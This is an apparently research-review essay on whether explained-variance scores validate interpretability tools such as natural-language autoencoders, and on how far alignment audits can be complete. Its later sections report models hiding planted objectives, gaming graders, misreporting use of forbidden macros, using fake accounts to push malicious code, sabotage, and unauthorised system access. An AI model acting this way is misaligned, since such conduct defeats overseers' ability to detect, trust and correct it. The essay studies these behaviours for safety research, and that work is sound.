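The outside team that reached an FVE of 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code also ran the most direct test of what FVE measures. In July 2026, they reported what happens when the warm start uses bad summaries.

The team first tested irrelevant additions. In one run, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence to every explanation, but reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps. In another run, Claude worked affection for Carthage into the summaries themselves, for example by comparing a list of shops to Carthage's merchant networks. Carthage still appeared in 9% of explanations after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 explanations out of 1,000 mentioned it, neither with any affection.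 The team attributes this to the verbalizer's limit of 150 tokens, since words about Carthage take up space without helping the reconstructor.

In the main experiment, Claude had to identify the important features of each text and then write something related to them but completely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century and that the workshop required silk, glue, scissors and plastic. Claude didn't follow the instruction perfectly, because it nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else.

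The team then trained an NLA on these false summaries in the usual way. They tested both NLAs on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations into claims and scored how true each one was of the text, giving partial credit generously. The team calls true claims "plausible" because a claim can be true of the text without describing what the model was computing.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
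|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The false statements greatly lowered FVE after the warm start, but reinforcement learning closed nearly all of the gap without making the explanations much more truthful. At the end, the two NLAs differed by 0.02 in FVE, but one NLA's claims were plausible about 11 times as often as the other's. Normal training also made the first NLA less truthful while its FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70. Lek and colleagues highlight the same two results in their discussion.

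The explanations from the two NLAs look similar. One test passage about strength training broke off at "exer", partway through the word "exercise". The normal NLA's explanation called the passage marketing for exercise and rehabilitation, which is partly right, and described a routine for elderly and disabled people, which is wrong. According to the other NLA's explanation, the passage described a book. Both explanations gave the last fragment correctly.

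The experiment was limited by a small, dated model, Qwen2.5-7B, and by little training data. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is far more accurate, with 64% of its claims about themes judged plausible, 28% of those about names and 24% of those about details. But its FVE is about 0.61, lower than either Qwen NLA's. The judge also compared claims with the text and not with the model's computation, of which nobody has a verified description. A false statement about the text could be a true statement about a mistake the model was making, though that is unlikely to account for more than 90% of the claims.

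### How false sentences can rebuild an activation

The team proposes two explanations for the result, and both could be right.

One possible reason for the high scores is that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction's accuracy. In earlier tests, removing the final paragraph of an explanation, which describes the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affected it. Claude's false summaries were usually right about the last token. The team tested this idea by training an NLA on only the last paragraph of the normal summaries. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps, compared with 780 steps for the main runs.

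Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. Its input was accurate but only repeated what the model had just read. The Claude NLAs scored in the same range, so a short quotation may be able to explain much of the variance that a typical NLA explains. This comparison is rough because the models and layers differ.

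The other explanation is that false statements can be informative if they are false in a regular way. Suppose a verbalizer says "this text is about cats" whenever the text is about dogs, and vice versa. The reconstructor will learn to map "cats" to the activations for texts about dogs. If the activations differ only in this respect, the FVE will be 1 and every explanation will be false. Reinforcement learning would not correct the swap, because correctly saying "dogs" would lead the reconstructor to produce the wrong activation and lower the reward. The penalty for moving away from the warm start probably makes correction even harder, since in this case the warm start taught the verbalizer to say false things.

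*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports codes like this in a controlled setting. Small models read stories or marketplace scenes generated from templates, so Dingeto knew exactly which statements were true. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and the reconstructor came to rely on some false wording. When Dingeto used a separately trained reconstructor, which had not learned the code, the share of these words that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect.

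Paraphrasing doesn't necessarily reveal such a code. If the reconstructor decodes "cats" as dogs, it may well decode "felines" and the French for "cats" as dogs too. The tests on the Claude NLAs are good evidence against a code in the choice of synonyms or the order of the passages, but they don't rule out a code in the content. Swapping in an independent reconstructor, as Dingeto did, is a better test for a code in the content. Dingeto's codes arose in toy models, and nobody has shown that the large NLAs use them.

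A simpler reason false claims survive is that most single claims hardly affect the score. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in a published Qwen NLA's explanations, one at a time, and found that the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the test missed most cases in a check where the activation was known to contain the topic. Masking the content words ruined the reconstruction but paraphrasing didn't, so the score seems to depend on the explanation's gist.

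Denamganaï compared each explanation with versions that changed only one claim, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright" in an explanation about a user's legal question. The original gave a better reconstruction only 60% of the time, with a margin of error that includes the 50% expected from guessing. The original did better than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons.

Geometry accounts for the difference. The reconstruction already missed the activation by an angle of about 22 degrees. Changing one word moved it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras, the new error is about

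√(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06

so a false word costs 0.06 degrees. Replacing the whole explanation with one for another conversation costs 24 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim cost 1.8 degrees on average, 30 times as much as a false word. During training, a verbalizer that fixed one false detail would earn almost nothing for it.

The 60% figure may make NLAs look slightly worse than they are. Denamganaï couldn't verify the original explanations, so he assumed they were true. But other researchers find that most specific claims in such explanations are false, so some of the comparisons were probably between two false claims. In those cases, there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to favor either one.

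### Why the verbalizer makes things up

These results explain why false details can survive training, but not where they come from. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) lists the verbalizer's tendencies as a language model among several likely causes. Once a language model has the information that a text is about a Korean dynasty, it can easily produce a king's name, which will usually fit the theme even if it's wrong.

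*Cycle consistent activation oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) reports the same pattern in a very similar system that Chalnev developed independently of Anthropic. The system used Qwen3-8B, and its warm start consisted of answering questions about activations and guessing nearby tokens, without summaries from Claude. Given a maths problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the system described Sarah giving away marbles, keeping the structure of the event but replacing the people and objects.

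Some details may be missing from the activation itself. Dingeto trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read properties directly from the activation. The probes recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general topic. A faithful verbalizer would omit such details, but omitting them earns no more reward than guessing.

In other cases, the activation contains a fact and the description gets it wrong. Chalnev gave the model simple sums and multiplications with two-digit answers and took the activation just before the answer. A probe identified the first digit correctly every time. The descriptions never gave the full answer and contained the right first digit about half the time. Probes also beat the descriptions on each of six text classification tasks, for instance by 88.5% to 72.5% at telling whether a film review was positive. A researcher who knows what to look for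 will usually do better with a probe, but a written description can reveal something nobody thought to look for.

Chalnev also points out that if the verbalizer can infer the problem from the activation, it may solve the problem itself while writing the description. The answer would then be correct, and might even help the reconstructor, although the model under study hadn't computed it yet.

### Rewards that ask for more than reconstruction

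Penalising false claims can make explanations more accurate, but it can also make them vague. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps in which Claude Opus 4.8 read the original text, rewarded correct claims and penalised incorrect ones. Accuracy improved substantially, and most other abilities were unaffected. In an earlier experiment, they had penalised false claims throughout training, and the explanations became vague. For a text announcing a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA falsely mentioned a student organisation at Berkeley and a club in Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty gave a true but much less specific description of an academic event in a "likely university setting".

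This approach also relies on a judge who can check the claims. A judge can check claims about the text by reading it, but not claims about what the model is planning.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead, because the usual reward overlooks some true information altogether. An explanation normally fits many possible activations. If μ is the average of those activations, and both the activations and the reconstruction have length 1, then the smallest average squared error that any reconstructor can achieve is

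2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" is true and useful because it rules out half of the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, as all four directions do. The best achievable error is therefore 2 with or without the explanation, so giving it doesn't improve the verbalizer's score.

In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a copy of the activation with random noise added, and the explanation is rewarded for helping to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points somewhere between right and up, the word "horizontal" is enough to show that the original pointed right. Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful as those of an ordinary NLA, and the share of unsupported claims fell from 78% to 61% for Gemma, from 84% to 72% for Qwen and from 81% to 73% for Apertus. Most claims were still unsupported,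 and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that a better reward for reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the text is true.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In Pythia-160M, a very small language model, this raised the share of true words in the verbalizer's statements from 6% to about 45%, with almost no loss in the quality of the model's predictions. Developers have to build the method into the model's training, and it works only for facts they choose in advance.

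### Finding an activation and describing it

In Chalnev's tests, 95.7% of the activations reconstructed from descriptions were closer to the right activation than to any other among 1,000 candidates. He says this "mostly confirms that the cycle is working", and doesn't show that the descriptions are good. Šekrst and Geld make the same distinction in philosophical terms. A description can identify something without being true of it. For example, people can find a man at a party from the description "the one drinking champagne" even if his glass contains water.

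Their example is an explanation that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model's decision to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to reconstruct the activation, the claim about the model's decision adds nothing to the FVE, and a false claim that affects the reconstruction equally little could replace it without changing the score. To test the claim, a researcher would have to change the state and see whether the model became blunter.

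They also argue that the deletion experiment measures closeness to the text and not truth, since false claims on the right subject helped the reconstructor more than unrelated ones. That goes a little too far, because a false claim about a Korean king still correctly conveys that the text concerns Korean history. The reconstructor benefits from whatever true information it can extract, even from false sentences. But human readers take such a sentence at face value and don't know which part to ignore.

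An FVE of 0.7 for an NLA therefore means that one particular reconstructor can recover 70% of the variance from its text, but FVE doesn't measure whether the text is true. The tests on known facts show that people can still learn from the text. Anthropic's advice to read explanations for their themes and confirm findings by other methods fits the evidence well.

The advice is hardest to follow for the statements that matter most, those about what a model believes or intends. Anyone can catch an invented quotation by looking at the text, and all the rates of false claims above come from checks of that kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their results don't extend to claims about the model's thinking, and nobody has measured how often an NLA gets those claims wrong.

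## Whether a high score shows that an audit is complete

An auditor who could trust every sentence in an NLA's explanations would still need to know what the explanations leave out. Contrary to the argument's fifth premise, the unexplained part can be small and still hide something that matters. A description that covers most of a model's activity can miss a dangerous behaviour, and an audit is complete only if it misses none. If a model deletes a user's files in one session out of 10,000, a perfect account of the other 9,999 doesn't make the model safe.

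### One token in 100,000

Suppose a feature is active on one token in 100,000, and its squared size there is ten times the average variance. On that token it outweighs everything else in a typical activation, but averaged over all tokens it adds only 10/100,000 of the total variance, or 0.01%. If a description that includes the feature scores 0.8000, one that leaves it out scores 0.7999. Most papers round to two or three decimal places, so the two scores would look the same.

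With a score of 0.8, the unexplained variance could include 2,000 features that each account for 0.01% of the total variance and are active on different tokens. With a score of 0.99, it could include 100. The score would have to exceed 0.9999 to rule out even one such feature.

A researcher who checked tokens one by one might notice such a large error. But if a feature's squared size were only a tenth of the average variance, its token wouldn't stand out, because the description's ordinary error is already a fifth of the variance.

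The calculation also assumes that the feature occurs in the sample. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, there is about a 90% chance that it never does. If a behaviour depends on a trigger, such as a particular phrase, the trigger may not occur in any general corpus, and then even a score of 1 on such a corpus is no evidence about the behaviour.

The premise has a weaker, probabilistic version. If a dangerous behaviour were equally likely to lie anywhere in the variance, a description covering 80% of the variance would have an 80% chance of including it. For a model with ten such behaviours, the chance of including all ten would be 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. For rare behaviours, the chance of including even one is below 80%, because training the description tends to leave out rare patterns.

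An auditor also has to read the description. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor who picked tokens at random would need to read about 300,000 explanations, or 150 million tokens of text, for a 95% chance of reaching a token where the feature is active. In practice, auditors start from transcripts in which the model did something odd, so what they find depends on which transcripts they choose, and FVE doesn't measure that.

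### A model with a planted objective

Researchers can test an auditing tool more directly by planting a problem in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) introduced this kind of test, called an auditing game. Four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the same model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training included fake documents about a fictional University of Oxford study of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, including harmless ones, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and harmful ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. Its hidden objective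 is to do whatever it believes reward models will score highly.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no information about the original test. The agent could talk to the model and, in some runs, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. The researchers had trained the NLA and the SAE on generic text that didn't mention the Oxford study.

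Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agent's reports. A report counted as a win if it established that the model knew about its biases as a documented phenomenon, for instance by naming the study. A list of odd behaviours wasn't enough. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until the grader matched their judgements, and then made no further changes. They had also added a clause giving credit for evidence from inside the model, because an older rubric undervalued it. That clause suits NLAs, but the grader applied it to reports based on SAEs too.

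The results depended on how much training data the agent could search:

| Training data available | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to between 12% and 15% | No reliable gain |
| All of it | Wins rose | No reliable gain |
| Only the pretraining text, including the Oxford documents | No gain | No reliable gain |

In a typical successful audit without training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA across the response, and found explanations describing the behaviour as an example of "known reward model biases". These mentions were most common at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

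Agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than agents that could search all the data. The pretraining-only agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The others assumed that the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

This is good evidence that NLAs help auditors, but not that an audit with an NLA is complete. At least 85% of the NLA audits done without training data missed the objective. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had already seen to the idea behind it, so an auditor who never asked for a recipe might not have learned about the chocolate.

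The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models, though they often mentioned individual biases. An NLA at that later layer could have explained all the variance in the activations and still left out a concept that those activations don't contain.

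### How an SAE's training text changed the outcome

SAEs had done better in earlier tests. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) gave the same auditing game to an AI agent that could use interpretability tools and search the training data. It won 13% of the time, often failing because it fixated on an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. They found that both the interpretability tools and the search were key to winning.

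However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that those agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the Oxford documents, and failed with an SAE trained on text without them. The SAE may therefore have worked as a search engine for incriminating documents. The newer results fit this explanation, since an SAE trained on generic text had entries for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. The two sets of win rates aren't directly comparable, because the newer test used a different auditor.

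An SAE trained on other text can still be useful. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model with Llama 3.3 70B and examined it with a published SAE that was not trained on the Oxford documents. Among the 20 entries most active at the start of the assistant's turn, they found one that was active both when the model acted on a range of biases and when it processed text about the Oxford study.

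In the original Llama model, though, that entry responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, which gives little hint of what it does in the altered model. An auditor who relied on a label like "technical content" would probably have skipped this useful entry. The researchers didn't run an auditing game, so they don't know whether the entry would have helped anyone find the objective.

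### Signs that a model suspects a test

Safety tests are informative only if models behave in them as they would in real use. In an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested.

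A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for such suspicions in Claude Opus 4.6 on seven alignment and nine capability evaluations. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and had another model judge whether it referred to a test. One positive judgment was enough to flag the whole transcript.

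The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic reports that the NLA flagged 26% of transcripts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. It flagged less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

The 5% threshold comes from a control group of 50 real coding sessions. The NLA flagged two of them, both conversations about designing evaluations. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.5% and 14%, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence. The rates of 16% and 26% are more convincing.

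Two of the researchers checked 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%. That agreement doesn't show that false alarms are rare, because each transcript has 50 chances to trigger one, and a judge that wrongly flagged 3% of explanations would flag 78% of innocent transcripts. The low rates on real use are better evidence.

The researchers also tried to change how strongly the model suspected a test. When they pushed its activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, the NLA's rate rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same each time, though several of the differences were within the noise. Together with the controls, these experiments are strong evidence that the NLA detects something related to suspicion.

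The NLA doesn't detect all of the model's suspicion. In the blackmail evaluation, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. This was the only evaluation in which the model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and the NLA flagged suspicion in fewer transcripts than the model voiced it in. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and only a small part of them voiced suspicion. If that part makes up 1% of a response, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it 61% of the time. But explanations of tokens right next to the voiced suspicion didn't mention it either, so reading more tokens might not have solved the problem.

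The rates also depend on how many tokens are read from each transcript, and the choice of 50 was arbitrary. If one token in 1,000 showed suspicion in every transcript, reading 50 tokens would flag about 5% of transcripts and reading 500 would flag 39%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions. The rates can show a developer that Opus 4.6 is more suspicious of one test than another, but a rate near zero doesn't show that the model suspected nothing.

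Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would take fewer resources, but the researchers point out that the model might work out the answer only when asked, and that a deceptive model might lie.

### Why a tool can be useful without covering everything

Many auditors would say that a tool should be judged by whether it raises hypotheses people can check, not by whether it is complete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take roughly this position, and their best evidence comes from problems that nobody had planted.

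Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations focused on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, well before the model wrote any Russian. In one conversation the user mentioned vodka, but the explanations referred to Russian before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

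In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. A separate method, which traces how SAE features influence one another, supported this account.

An NLA helped reveal a more worrying behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros in a piece of code, but it used one and added a variable indicating that it hadn't. According to the NLA's explanations, the model was thinking about how to mislead the grader.

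The researchers found the faulty training examples even though the NLA for Opus 4.6 explained only about 61% of the variance. A confirmed finding is valuable no matter how much the tool leaves out. An unsupervised tool can also reveal things nobody would have thought to ask about, as with the Russian answers. On this view, success in an auditing game is direct evidence that a tool is useful, and much better evidence than its FVE.

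This is a good defence of NLAs, but it doesn't support the fifth premise. A clean result is stronger evidence the more likely the audit was to find a problem if there was one. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. That chance falls only to 8.6% if the audit would catch such an objective 15% of the time, and to 3.2% if it would catch one 70% of the time.

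The relevant measure is the detection rate, which researchers can estimate from auditing games but not from FVE. Bricken and colleagues built an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel, and it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Even then, a person had to review many transcripts that were only potentially concerning.

### What planted problems cannot show

A detection rate of 70% for planted behaviours may not hold for natural ones, since planted behaviours may be unrepresentative, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge. They also developed their agents partly on the same auditing game they used to test them, which could have inflated the results.

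Some planted problems are probably easier to find than natural ones. Researchers often plant a behaviour by training a model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave traces in the model's activations even on unrelated text. The Haiku model was trained on documents that described its biases in plain English. The NLA started as a copy of that model, so it already had some information about the Oxford study and the vocabulary to describe it. A goal that emerged gradually during training might have no name and no document describing it.

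An NLA may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger sets off. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it. The researchers don't know how often this limits NLAs, though it hasn't been an obvious problem in their audits.

In another test, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work by deleting data, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers. Auditors who didn't know which models had been trained this way identified all three and flagged none of the normal models. But Anthropic hadn't trained the three to hide their sabotage, so the result doesn't show that auditors would catch a model that hides it.

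Planted problems can also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their Llama model to resist questions about its objective, and afterwards it almost never confessed, even to an interrogator who already knew the secret. A model whose problem arose naturally might have no such training.

A wider range of planted behaviours would reduce the risk of relying on one unusual case. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with planted behaviours, including opposition to AI regulation and hidden loyalties. But someone had to think of each behaviour. Researchers can say that an agent found 7 out of 10 behaviours because they planted all 10. In a new model nobody knows the total, so nobody can calculate what share of its dangerous behaviours an audit has found.

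### What developers infer from their audits

Developers use interpretability tools to detect behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes an example. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary, in coding environments where models were especially likely to game the grading, they showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes and actively exploited the grader in 6%. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, but not the code itself. These claims are about what the tools found, so they don't depend on the tools having found everything.

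Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses what the company's audits may have missed. Anthropic claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, based on its alignment assessment, its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and an analysis of how it trained the current models. None of these arguments concerns how much of the models' internal activity anyone has described.

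Anthropic makes a different argument about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It claims that the expected harm is low and that other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that models may suspect they are being tested more often than it believes. The distinction makes sense because a random sample of a model's behaviour will probably reveal a problem that is present almost everywhere, but can easily miss one that depends on an unusual situation, just as an average hides a rare feature.

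METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's risk report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the report. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a wider problem in researchers' lack of settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

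One of Anthropic's searches has turned out to be incomplete. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. That set included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, one of the models that Anthropic had audited with NLAs.

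A higher FVE wouldn't have helped, because the missing transcripts weren't part of the search. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. In the system card for its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" and gave the disclosed incidents as the reason.

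## What the score is good for and what should be reported with it

Researchers can't use FVE to certify an audit, but most who report it have a simpler question, such as whether a new dictionary reconstructs activations better than the last one. FVE works well for that because it takes little compute, needs no human labels and has fixed reference points. It also tracks progress within a training run, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found with the Claude NLAs.

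The score can also show where a description needs more capacity. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders to imitate the MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) of Qwen3-8B, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. With ten active features in every layer, the transcoder left 5% to 12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. They then fixed only the total number of active features and let training distribute them across layers. The middle layers got more features, and the unexplained variance in layers 15 to 19 fell by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

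They also found that doubling the size of the dictionary lowers the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowers it by about 9%. A researcher can use these rules to predict the error of a larger dictionary before training it, and check the prediction afterwards. This doesn't require knowing what any feature means, just as breeders can use heritability to predict the response to selection without knowing what any gene does.

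A very low score is also informative. A description that scores 0.1 leaves out nine tenths of the variance in the activations, however convincing its features look. Finding out whether the model uses what is missing requires another measurement.

### Scores based on the model's output

Loss recovered and the KL divergence, which are based on the model's predictions, can rank two descriptions in the opposite order from FVE.

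In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders with a much simpler description that keeps only the MLP's most active neurons. On Gemma 3 4B, this description did badly at first, with a negative FVE and a high KL divergence. After they trained a linear correction to its output, the model's predictions were closer to the original model's than they were with transcoders, although the neurons still reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately. Further corrections improved the reconstruction but not the predictions, so some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to be irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

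When researchers replace many layers at once, they can give each replacement either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier replacements. They can also replace one layer at a time. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that a perfectly faithful replacement would score about the same under all three procedures. A large gap between the scores is therefore a warning that the replacements may not be faithful, even if one of the scores looks good.

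Small errors at each layer can add up. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with a transcoder whose normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. They chose prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text.

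Scores based on the output also have a weakness, because a description can produce the right predictions through a different computation from the model's, as some SAEs trained on the output seem to do.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Circuit tracing tries to describe how a model gets from its input to its output. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the activation at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a single prompt, they graph how the input tokens affect features, how features affect later features, and how these affect the predicted token. The graph also contains error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reconstruct and can't be traced back to their causes.

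Two scores measure how much of the influence in the graph avoids the error nodes. Researchers calculate them by ignoring the sign of each connection and rescaling the connections so that the inputs to each node add up to 1.

- The completeness score is the share of a node's input that comes from something other than error nodes, averaged over all nodes. Nodes with more influence on the prediction count for more.
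- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the prediction that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens without meeting an error node.

Suppose the prediction depends on a chain of features, and every node in the chain gets 90% of its input from the node before it and 10% from an error node. Completeness is 0.90 however long the chain is. The replacement score is 0.73 (0.9³) for a chain of three steps and 0.35 (0.9¹⁰) for a chain of ten.

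The choice of score can therefore make a large difference. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report completeness of 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with separate transcoders for each layer, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Zhuo and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the active features in a cross-layer transcoder:

| Design | Active features per token | FVE | Replacement | Completeness |
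|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

One could correctly say that the best of these explains 73%, 62% or 90% of the model, depending on the measure. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training such transcoders, reports a similar spread for two smaller models, with 0.7 to 0.8 for explained variance, 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness.

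JumpReLU has the worst FVE in the table but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute that score to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths that avoid the error nodes. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that, in the extreme case, the complete set of original neurons has a replacement score of 1, though it makes nothing easier to understand. A replacement score should therefore be reported with the number of active features and some evidence that people can interpret them.

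These graphs treat the attention weights as fixed, so they can also leave out much of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three dates, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to features for the letter B in the question. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, which is what most people would want explained. Neither score counts influence on attention, so a graph can score well while omitting the important step.

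### How the method of removal changes a score

Other researchers look for a circuit, a small set of components that carries out one task. They test it by removing everything else and checking whether the model can still do the task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the resulting faithfulness scores are less objective than they look.

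They re-examined the GPT-2 circuit for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Its discoverers had measured how strongly the model prefers the right name to the wrong one, as a difference between its raw scores for the two names. With the rest of the model removed, the circuit kept 87% of this difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes:

- Cutting individual connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores. When the test also distinguished between token positions, as the original had, the median was well over 100%.
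- Replacing the removed parts with values from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with an average.
- Removing parts at every token position, instead of only where the circuit didn't need them, also lowered the scores.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used exactly the same method. Some combinations gave scores below zero. The original researchers might have settled on a different circuit if they had used another method.

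As with FVE, the score also depends on whether researchers divide the totals or average the ratios for individual prompts. Averaging the ratios gave substantially higher scores for this circuit.

Part of the disagreement arises because different methods of removing parts of a model test different things. If researchers set the removed parts to zero, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model predict a name next. If they replace those parts with their averages over similar sentences, that information survives, and the circuit only has to determine which name is right. Both are reasonable things to study. Miller and colleagues conclude that a task can't be separated from the method of removal, so a paper should name the method and explain why it fits the question.

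### Averages and worst cases

The Mary and John circuit also works much better on average than on individual prompts. Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. Very high and very low scores can cancel out in an average, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well.

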